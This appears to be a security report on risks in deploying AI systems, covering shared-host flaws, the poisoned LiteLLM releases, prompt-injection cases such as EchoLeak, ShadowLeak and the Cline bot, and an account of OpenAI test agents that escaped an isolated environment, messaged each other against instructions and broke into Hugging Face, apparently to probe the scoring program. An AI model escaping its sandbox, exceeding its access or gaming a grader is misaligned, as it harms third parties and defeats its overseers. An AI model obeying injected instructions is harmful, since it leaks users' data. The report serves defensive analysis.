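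Hosts sometimes find intruders themselves. In June 2024, Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces and had to reset keys and tokens, according to TechTarget. But Replicate learned of its flaw from Wiz, and Cloudflare learned of the GLM-5.3 leak from Gadi Evron, a researcher at Knostic, who reported it through Cloudflare's reward programme. Cloudflare fixed the fault 13 days after it began and published its report 47 days later. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that outside researchers had also found a separate flaw in its container service, which could expose data left on disk by earlier customers' programs. A deployer depends on the host to find such flaws and tell its customers about them. The longer the host keeps customers' prompts, the more an intruder can read.

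### Separate machines, stronger walls or encrypted memory

**A dedicated machine** runs no other customers' containers, so an attacker who escapes from a container elsewhere doesn't land on the machine that holds Pell's files. This is expensive for a small company. At $2 an hour, a machine costs about $1,460 a month, busy or not, and Pell spends $200 on its assistant. A dedicated machine also doesn't protect the systems that customers still share. The researchers reached Replicate's queue over the network, so a customer who had a private machine but used that queue would have been just as exposed. The host's administrators also keep the same access.

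**Stronger isolation** usually means giving each customer a virtual machine with its own kernel. Ben-Sasson and Riancho also suggest gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel. With virtual machines, the NVIDIA flaws would have made an attacker administrator of only their own machine. This protection depends on the host keeping its own passwords out of that machine, because at both Replicate and DigitalOcean, credentials left there gave access to the rest of the system. Virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports one that let a virtual machine read the underlying machine's memory in live sandboxes at the hosting company Vercel, though researchers took full control only in the laboratory. The host can still inspect a customer's memory and disk, which weakens secrecy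 but helps the host investigate break-ins.

**Confidential computing** also protects data from the host. A trusted execution environment keeps data encrypted in memory even while a program uses it, so an intruder with the host's rights can't read it. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which Pell can check before sending any prompts. But a malicious model or a flawed inference server runs inside the protected area, next to the data. If several customers shared one protected server, a fault like the one at Cloudflare could still mix up their text.

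The host of such a system can see how busy the machine is and when and how much traffic arrives, but it can't read the prompts and replies to look for misuse, or see much of what an intruder does inside. The deployer would have to log this activity and read the logs, which Pell has never done. For Pell, a host that gives each customer a virtual machine and a separate queue is probably the better choice. A hospital that can't let the host read its patients' records has a stronger reason to pay for encrypted memory and for staff to watch the logs.

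## The poisoned release of the LiteLLM gateway

Virtual machines and encrypted memory can't protect Pell Boats from malicious software that Pell itself installs. In a software supply-chain attack, criminals add malicious code to a program that people already use, and the victims install it with their next update. TeamPCP, the group that Oligo links to the hijacked Ray clusters, did this to the LiteLLM gateway on 24 March 2026. In this section, "owner" means the deployer that runs the gateway.

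### What a gateway holds

An attacker who breaks into the gateway gets access to all of Pell's model accounts, not just the one they could reach with a key stolen from a single application. If the gateway calls models on Amazon Bedrock, the attacker may also get access to Pell's cloud account.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how an outsider could get from the gateway to the cloud account. Researchers at Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, and nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or needed no login. Anyone who got in that way could exploit a flaw in LiteLLM's custom safety filters to run programs with full rights on the machine and steal its cloud credentials.

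A firewall would keep those intruders out. TeamPCP didn't need to reach any gateway, because the owners downloaded its code themselves.

### From a security scanner to the package index

BerriAI, which maintains LiteLLM, tests and publishes its releases on an automated build system. One of the tests used Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the security company Endor Labs as saying that an automated bot stole an access token from the Trivy project on 28 February, and that Aqua's clean-up left some of the access in place. TeamPCP used that access three weeks later.

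On 19 March, the group published a malicious version of Trivy, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, so that build systems set to use one of those versions received the attackers' code.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that let the scanner steal their credentials. Their build system did not require a particular version of Trivy. It kept long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables, which are settings that running programs can read. And every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read the publishing credentials even though it did not need them.

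At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, TeamPCP used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Endor Labs found 12 lines in the packaged gateway that were not in LiteLLM's public source code, so a programmer who read the source would not have seen them.

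Those 12 lines ran when Python loaded the gateway module, so a program that used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models would not have triggered them. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python runs any code in `.pth` files every time it starts, so the malware ran with every Python program in the same installation, including programs that did not use LiteLLM.

### What the malware took

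The malware searched for almost anything that could give access to another system. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI Package* (2026) lists among the targets environment variables, where many gateways keep their model keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that programmers use to log in to other machines. The malware also requested temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service and tried to steal everything in AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores passwords, according to the official advisory reproduced in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026).

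It encrypted all this so that only the attackers could read it and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`. TeamPCP had registered the `litellm.cloud` domain the afternoon before, and an administrator could easily mistake it for one of LiteLLM's own. Even an owner who had recorded the traffic could not have told from the recording which secrets were stolen.

To keep its access, the malware installed a background program called "System Telemetry Service", which contacted a second domain every 50 minutes and ran whatever the attackers had put there. On a Kubernetes cluster, the malware copied the cluster's secrets and tried to start a container with full rights on every machine to install the same backdoor there. Deleting only LiteLLM would have left the backdoor running.

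Nothing in this list is specific to AI. Trend Micro, a security company, concludes that the campaign did not single out AI systems, but that gateways were especially valuable to the attackers.

### How long the releases were available

Published figures for how long the poisoned packages were available range from about 40 minutes to more than five hours, and both extremes come from the maintainer. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined the project after 40 minutes, which stopped further installations. In the same update, the maintainer tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. Dholakia and Jaff say their team and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, so the longer figure includes hours when nobody could install them. FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM in its product, gives 46 minutes in its analysis *LiteLLM Hack* and puts the quarantine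 at 11:25.

The right figure is almost certainly the 2 hours and 32 minutes in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which puts the quarantine at about 13:11, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the records. FutureSearch's own evidence also rules out the shorter figures. One of its engineers downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58 and reported it by email that same minute, which matches PyPI's record of a first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

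The correction matters to anyone estimating their own risk. If Pell rebuilt its gateway once a day at a random time and always took the newest version, its chance of installing the malware was about 3% for a 40-minute window, but more than 10% for the actual window.

It also explains why the download counts differ. FutureSearch's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 1,020 a minute, seems to cover only the first part of the attack. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period, or about 780 a minute.

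### The crash that gave it away

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) contains the engineer's record of the discovery. At 10:58, six minutes after version 1.82.8 was uploaded, the engineer's code editor started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM. The editor automatically fetched the newest version, although the engineer had not asked for LiteLLM.

The malware had a fault. Its `.pth` file started a second copy of Python to steal data, but that copy also read the `.pth` file on starting and launched a third, and so on. Soon about 11,000 processes were running and the laptop became very slow. The engineer forced the laptop to restart at 11:09, just as the malware was installing its backdoor, when the backdoor's file was still empty.

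The engineer then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, what had happened. It attributed the problem to a runaway loop in ordinary programming tools and at first said the encoded commands were not malware. The engineer kept pressing, and at 11:40 the agent found the malicious file. By 12:04, FutureSearch had told PyPI and LiteLLM, published a warning and posted it on Reddit. Detection on that laptop took 42 minutes and was prompted by a crash the attackers had not intended.

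The theft would probably have been discovered even if the thieves had written better code, though Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) argues that it would have gone unnoticed and would still be going on. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), researchers had a clue that the target had more than 35,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and one of them used it to identify LiteLLM. OpenSourceMalware reports that another user found the `.pth` file after installing a different program that depends on LiteLLM.

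TeamPCP also announced itself at 12:56 by changing the descriptions of 15 BerriAI projects on GitHub to "teampcp owns BerriAI". FutureSearch's warning had been public for almost an hour by then, so the group may have had no secret left to protect, which weakens the announcement as evidence that it wasn't trying to hide.

A better comparison is Telnyx, a telephone software package that TeamPCP poisoned three days later. Someone reported it after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and PyPI quarantined it after 3 hours and 42 minutes, but many people were already looking for the group's work by that day. Without the fault, the LiteLLM releases would probably have stayed up for some hours more, or perhaps a few days. Version 1.82.7 didn't have the fault because it had no `.pth` file, and FutureSearch added it to its warning only at 12:30. If the attackers had released only that version, somebody would have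 had to read the code to raise the first alarm.

### Confirmed losses and estimates

FutureSearch is a confirmed victim. The laptop held SSH keys, a Google Cloud login and database passwords, and the engineer had to assume the attackers had them all. FutureSearch's first warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, describes the damage as minimal and reports no leak of user data. BerriAI was also a victim. Besides altering the 15 descriptions, the attackers overwrote the front pages of 182 projects belonging to its chief executive.

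The larger numbers are estimates of exposure. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, gives figures of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is over three and a half times the number of downloads PyPI recorded. Companies that keep their own copies of packages could explain some of the gap, but the estimate may also include pipelines that merely use LiteLLM.

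Download counts are a poor measure of how many victims there were. An automated build system may download the same package for every test, so one company can appear hundreds of times. People also download packages to inspect them, as FutureSearch's own engineer did at 11:58. FutureSearch nevertheless treats each of the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 through pip, Python's standard installer, as an infected environment.

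### Why a private gateway would have caught it too

Even with no public address and a firewall that blocked all incoming connections, Pell's gateway would have fetched the update, run it and sent the credentials out, because the malware needed only outgoing connections. Many of the machines at risk, such as programmers' laptops and build systems, were never meant to accept incoming connections.

**Pinned versions** would have stopped the March attack for anyone who used them. Pinning a package means naming the exact version to install, ideally in a lock file that also records a checksum, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned packages, and its users were unaffected. But FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. FutureSearch had restricted LiteLLM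 to an older version in its own main code, but the malware came in through an editor plug-in with no such restriction.

Pinning LiteLLM to one version can also keep out security fixes. Many owners went back to 1.82.6, the last clean version before the attack, but that version has a flaw in how it checks API keys, which was fixed in 1.83.7. Keeping the gateway off the internet does help against such a flaw, because an attacker has to send the gateway a request to exploit it. PyPI suggests a "cooldown" that refuses any version less than about three days old, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. This would have kept out both poisoned releases in March.

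**Release signing** lets users check that a package came from the project's official build system. FutureSearch argues that PyPI's version of this, Trusted Publishers, would have prevented the attack because it replaces long-lived upload credentials with tokens that expire quickly. Trusted Publishers would have blocked the route TeamPCP took, but the group also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account and might have tampered with the official build instead.

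LiteLLM began signing its container images after March, but in a different attack on 21 October, its official system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. An intruder used the key to enter an internal tool and steal a GitHub token with control over every LiteLLM project. With further stolen tokens, the intruder started the release under one identity and approved it under another. Approval normally required a device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish faster.

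Users who checked the signature in October would have found it valid. The container image was not safe this time either, because the labels `latest` and `main-stable` both pointed to infected images, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* ("LiteLLM 1.107.0 was a credential stealer") (Cornelißen, 2026). The malware also copied model providers' keys from the gateway's database. The maintainers noticed after about 80 minutes, and PyPI stopped distributing the package about 25 minutes later.

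**Limits on outbound traffic** suit a gateway unusually well because it connects to so few addresses. Pell's gateway needs to reach two or three model providers, its own database and little else. A firewall that allowed only those addresses would have blocked both of the March domains, so the malware could have collected Pell's credentials but not sent them out. A list of known bad addresses would not have blocked a domain registered the day before.

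Build systems are harder to restrict because they need access to sites such as GitHub. If the malicious Trivy code could not reach the attackers' server, it tried to create a public project in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there. A firewall that allowed GitHub would have let the data through.

**Credential rotation**, which means cancelling credentials and issuing new ones, could have broken the chain at several points. Aqua could have finished rotating its credentials after the February theft. LiteLLM had up to five days to replace its publishing credentials between the poisoning of Trivy and the first malicious upload. By October, it had had almost five months to cancel the exposed key, because the team spotted the mistake in May and removed the file but never revoked the key.

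Deployers who rotate their credentials limit the damage only if they act quickly. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, someone was testing which AI models they could use with stolen AWS credentials. Wiz identified this as LLMjacking and estimated 49,000 downloads. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

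Pell would have to replace its model keys and every other credential the gateway's machine could reach, including the booking database's password. It would also have to do this from a clean machine, since malware still running can steal the new credentials too. After the FutureSearch engineer deleted the malicious files, reopening the editor triggered the package again.

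## EchoLeak and the hijacking of assistants through what they read

The criminals who poisoned LiteLLM needed somebody to install their code, but an outsider can hijack some AI assistants without any code, by sending them something to read. In a prompt injection, a model treats an outsider's text as an instruction. The attacker may type the text into a chat box or, in an indirect prompt injection, hide it in an email, web page or document that an assistant reads while working for someone else. In this section, "owner" means the deployer, the company whose staff or customers use the assistant.

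### Why a model follows instructions in its reading

Suppose a stranger emails Pell Boats a page of questions about cancellations, with a sentence in the middle saying that the office must refund the full deposit to anyone called Hart without checking the dates. Pell's data pipeline copies the email into the store that the booking assistant searches. Weeks later, a customer called Hart asks for a refund. Pell's application finds the email because the email is about refunds, and the model reads the stranger's sentence alongside Pell's own instructions.

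Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, attributes the problem to models receiving all this text as a single sequence of tokens. Developers insert markers between the parts and train models to give some parts more authority than others. But this training produces a tendency rather than a fixed rule, and attackers can imitate the markers.

The stranger needed no password or open port, because Pell's software passed the message to the model. Attackers can use almost any field that outsiders can fill in. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested a bank's assistant by sending a two-cent transfer with instructions in its description. When the recipient asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app.

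### How EchoLeak worked

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Microsoft hosts Copilot, which at the time used OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and published it that June. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open a file or click on anything.

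The attack began with an email from outside the company. Microsoft had a classifier, a program that checks incoming text for instructions aimed at the model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the classifier let the email through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Such search systems often turn the question and each passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An ordinary email would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote one long email with many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each. A question about any of these topics could bring the instructions into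 the prompt.

The researchers also considered a subtler method, swapping a few characters in each copy of a text, such as 5 for s. The similarity of two texts is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. In one OpenAI embedding model, the swaps lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, which is less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". An attacker could therefore spread copies over many topics while keeping them readable to the language model. The researchers chose the headings because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

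The instructions directed the reader to put the most sensitive information available in a web address. Copilot had such information because it searches everything the employee is allowed to read. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent.

The attacker still had to get the data out. Copilot's answers could include links, and if an employee clicked one that led to the attacker's server and had the secret in its address, the server would record it. Copilot removed outside links written in the usual format but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. The variant also worked for images, which a browser loads automatically, so the employee did not have to click.

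As a remaining safeguard, the browser would load images only from approved domains, and the attacker's wasn't one of them. But Microsoft Teams was approved, and it had a service that would fetch any web address passed to it. The researchers pointed the image at this service, which then contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address. In the email, the researchers also asked the reader never to refer to it, "for compliance reasons", so Copilot didn't name it as a source.

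### Whether anyone was harmed

No customer is known to have lost data through EchoLeak. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). A copy of the company's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) marks "Exploited" as "No". Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service that forwarded the data, so it could have searched its own records for such an attack, but it did not explain how it checked in either the statement or the advisory.

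According to Ravia, deployers had no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, and Microsoft had to repair the service on its own servers. Goldman reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Aim's technology chief, Adir Gruss, considered five months a very long time for the repair and attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the flaw.

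Similar flaws have kept appearing. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports another attack chain in August 2026, CoSnitch, which used malicious web addresses and planted false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its servers too.

Attackers have also started trying this outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their assistants. These finds don't prove that any assistant obeyed. Legitimate companies have used the technique as well. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents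 prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse, and that it has now promised to stop.

### Which records would show the attack

An EchoLeak attack would have been hard to notice because the assistant uses the employee's own permissions to read files, and does so to answer a question the employee really asked. In the academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) write that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken image or link.

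| Event | What ordinary records show | What would reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | One more message from outside | The full text of the email |
| Copilot retrieves it | An employee asking about leave | A list of the passages behind each answer and where they came from |
| Copilot copies a secret into an address | An employee's account reading permitted files | The full prompt and reply, including hidden formatting |
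| The browser loads the image | A connection to Microsoft Teams | The full address requested, including the attacker's domain |

An investigator would need to match these records by time and user. A prompt log that kept only the employee's question would omit the outsider's instructions, and a firewall log that kept only domain names would show only a connection to Teams. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping prompts, sources and outgoing requests, with privacy protections. The log needs protection because it contains the secrets an attacker would want to steal.

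Sometimes the outgoing request does not pass through the owner's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find private information and visit a web address containing it. The agent made the visit from the provider's machines, so the user's browser and company security software might record nothing, and only the provider could be sure of having a record of it. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests.

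Checking an agent's activity afterwards is also hard work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that many agents display the tools they used, but that these histories are too long and complicated for people to review well. Software could instead search for a suspicious combination, such as an answer that draws on both an outside email and a confidential file and contains a link to an unfamiliar site.

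### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition, with a $40,000 prize fund, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and the contestant controlled one piece of text it would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

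The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker usually would not, but can keep sending emails. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. In practice, the risk depends heavily on the task. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, nobody beat Opus 4.5, so an attacker might fail every time at one task and succeed fairly quickly at another.

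Better training seems to help. The organisers reran a set of successful attacks on all the models and two others. Of these attacks, 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the gap is partly because the set included attacks already known to work on the older model. Letting Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, reason before answering had a smaller effect, reducing the attack success rate from 35% to 30%.

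But a newer model is not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average without added defences. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12.6% of runs, compared with 26.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5, and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. These averages are higher than the competition's partly because the competition counted every contestant's failed experiments.

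The highest success rates come from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested models that turn industrial documents into paperwork such as customs classifications and inspection reports. Of 3,000 injections, 1,953 succeeded (65.1%). Attempts to falsify the result worked best, succeeding in 74% of trials on procurement and 97% of trials on predicting when machines need maintenance. An instruction to enter a different value in a form may be especially hard to recognise, because the model's task is to fill in values.

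### Filters and limits on what an assistant can do

Input filters inherently struggle with such attacks. The EchoLeak email looked like instructions to an employee, which companies send all day. Ravia adds that developers have too few examples of real injections to train a good classifier. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that attackers can also disguise instructions by encrypting them, and that filters scanning input as static text can miss them. A filter that stops most attacks is still worth having, but its failure rate on known examples is a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who studies it. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers adapted to defences with a reported attack success rate of zero and got past them.

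Gruss goes further and blames the basic design of agents, which process trusted and untrusted data together. He thinks the long-term solution is to separate the two more clearly, either in the models or in the applications built on them.

System designers can prevent data theft without waiting for a model that always distinguishes instructions from data. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so if the owner removes one, the theft fails even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

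The first option is to restrict the data. Pell's database tool could let the assistant look up only the booking of the customer it is talking to. An injected instruction could then expose that booking but not the whole list. Reddy and Gujral also suggest separating sources by trust, so that an assistant never combines outside email with internal documents unless the user asks it to. They write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", although in their own table of defences they mark this measure as unable to stop the final leak. Their written argument is more convincing, because separation would keep the injected instructions and the secrets out of the same prompt. The table is theoretical, as they ran no experiments.

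This separation makes an assistant less useful. A salesperson may want an answer that combines a customer's email with the company's price list, and asking permission every time would be tedious.

Blocking outgoing channels has fewer drawbacks, but blocking them all is difficult. Microsoft restricted where images could come from, but the restriction failed because one approved service would contact any address on request. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a set of flaws that could let customer data leave through DNS, the system that looks up the network address behind a domain name. An attacker who owns a domain can receive data as part of the name being looked up, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Owners therefore have to check the list of approved domains, what each approved service can forward, and name lookups.

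Closing every outgoing channel would not have helped the bank's customers, because the assistant showed its phishing message to the person already using it. It also would not prevent a false entry in an inspection report or a refund to Hart. For actions like these, the owner needs checks outside the model. Pell's payment tool could calculate the largest refund its cancellation terms allow and reject any higher request from the model. Staff could approve unusual cases, provided there are few enough that they actually read them.

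### The Cline attack of February 2026

Restrictions on an assistant can also fail when it shares resources with a system that has more access. Cline, which makes an AI programming tool, used a bot to sort the problem reports that people posted on its GitHub page. According to Willison (2026), the bot ran Anthropic's Claude Code with permission to execute commands, and its prompt included the title of each report. Anyone could therefore write a title that led the bot to install and run a program. Cline had kept the credentials for publishing its software away from the bot, but Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the attack also poisoned a cache, a store of files that build jobs reuse. Through a shared cache, a job with few rights can affect one that holds valuable credentials.

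On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that the release was unauthorised and says the exposure lasted about eight hours. About 4,000 people or machines downloaded it, according to a blog quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline notes that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the release contained no malicious code, but a thief with the same token could have published malware like that found in LiteLLM.

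The blog and Snyk both attribute the attack to the prompt injection. Snyk says the flaw was exploited eight days after a researcher, Adnan Khan, published it on 9 February, but that was when the false release appeared. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that Cline merged a fix about half an hour after Khan's post and removed the vulnerable bot that day. If the attacker got in through the bot, they must have planted the instructions by then. The timeline also lists test reports, dated no later than 31 January, from an account called "glthub-actions", a misspelling of GitHub's own build service. Cline withdrew the false release within a working day, but at least 17 days after those tests.

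## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test in an environment that was meant to be isolated from the internet. Nobody had directed them to do so, unlike in the Cline case, where an attacker tricked somebody else's agent. Two owners had a chance to notice: OpenAI, which developed, hosted and deployed the agents, and Hugging Face, which hosted the systems they broke into.

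### How the agents left the test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into the target program. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks.

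The test machines had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software from an internal package server that had one. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents found flaws in this server and reached the internet through it. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

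METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They could already produce the flags by cheating, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained each one. Hugging Face believed instead that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's account is more convincing because Hugging Face could see what the intruder did but not its reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the scoring program did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

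### One timeline for both companies

| Time (UTC) | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI | Agents first reach the internet through the package server; around this time, a team notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI | An alert leads responders to the agents, but the test continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over the package server, and staff take it offline |
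| 7 July | OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10 July, 09:41 | OpenAI | An agent shares 14 leaked credentials that can write to Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face | A production server discloses its internal settings to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Hugging Face | Agents run their first command on a production server |
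| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face | The last recorded action takes place, on the day staff cut off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI | An alert flags unusual use of internal identities |
| 20 July | Both | The companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
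| 21 July | OpenAI | The company announces that its models were responsible |

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this first contact to 16 July from a conference talk, but OpenAI's later report gives the 17th.)

A routine request from OpenAI revealed the connection to Hugging Face's break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outsider's account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI would probably have made the request even if Hugging Face had never published anything, but Hugging Face could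 recognise the credentials only because it had detected the theft itself.

### The way in through dataset processing

People upload datasets as well as models to Hugging Face, and the website shows the first rows of each dataset. A production server, which Hugging Face calls a worker, has to open the file to produce this preview. Workers therefore routinely handle files from strangers, as did the shared hosts that ran customers' models.

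The agents needed an account that could upload files. They found 14 working credentials that other people had exposed in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could in principle have searched its public datasets for credentials it had issued, but OpenAI says an agent had to reconstruct these, so a simple search might have missed them.

On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that listed one of the worker's own files as the location of its contents. The worker opened the file and displayed it as if it were part of the dataset. The preview included passwords and tokens that the worker used to reach other systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face checked the web addresses that a dataset could point to, but the check didn't cover files on the worker.

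At that point the agents could read files but not run programs. About eleven and a half hours later, a second flaw let them run programs too. The worker treated part of a dataset's description as a template to fill in, and code hidden in the template ran on the machine. Hugging Face has closed both routes.

The agents then spread by using credentials they found. They requested the worker's identity from the cloud's metadata service, as Wiz's researchers had done earlier. According to noze, Hugging Face did not block containers' access to that service across the whole cluster until after the July intrusion, despite Wiz's advice. A set-up error had given one stolen credential's account full administrator rights. The agents had administrator-level access to parts of several clusters within 13 hours of running their first command on a worker.

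Before all this, the agents had taken control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud host, had left open to the internet without a login. They ran much of the attack from there. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. According to the updated version of OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), its models used four outside accounts on four services during the incident, all with credentials that someone had left in public.

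### What the agents accessed

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers and took full control of at least one of the machines hosting them. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging. They also changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software, but nobody merged or released it.

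Customers lost much less. Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), says the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. They also read records of searches on the dataset server. The agents seem not to have sought other customer data. That was lucky for Hugging Face and is little reassurance about its defences, since an intruder looking for valuable models could have used the same credentials to go after them.

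Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's report. Carreira noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. But OpenAI found that agents copied rows from other people's private datasets into public ones, where anyone could have read them.

### How long each company took to notice

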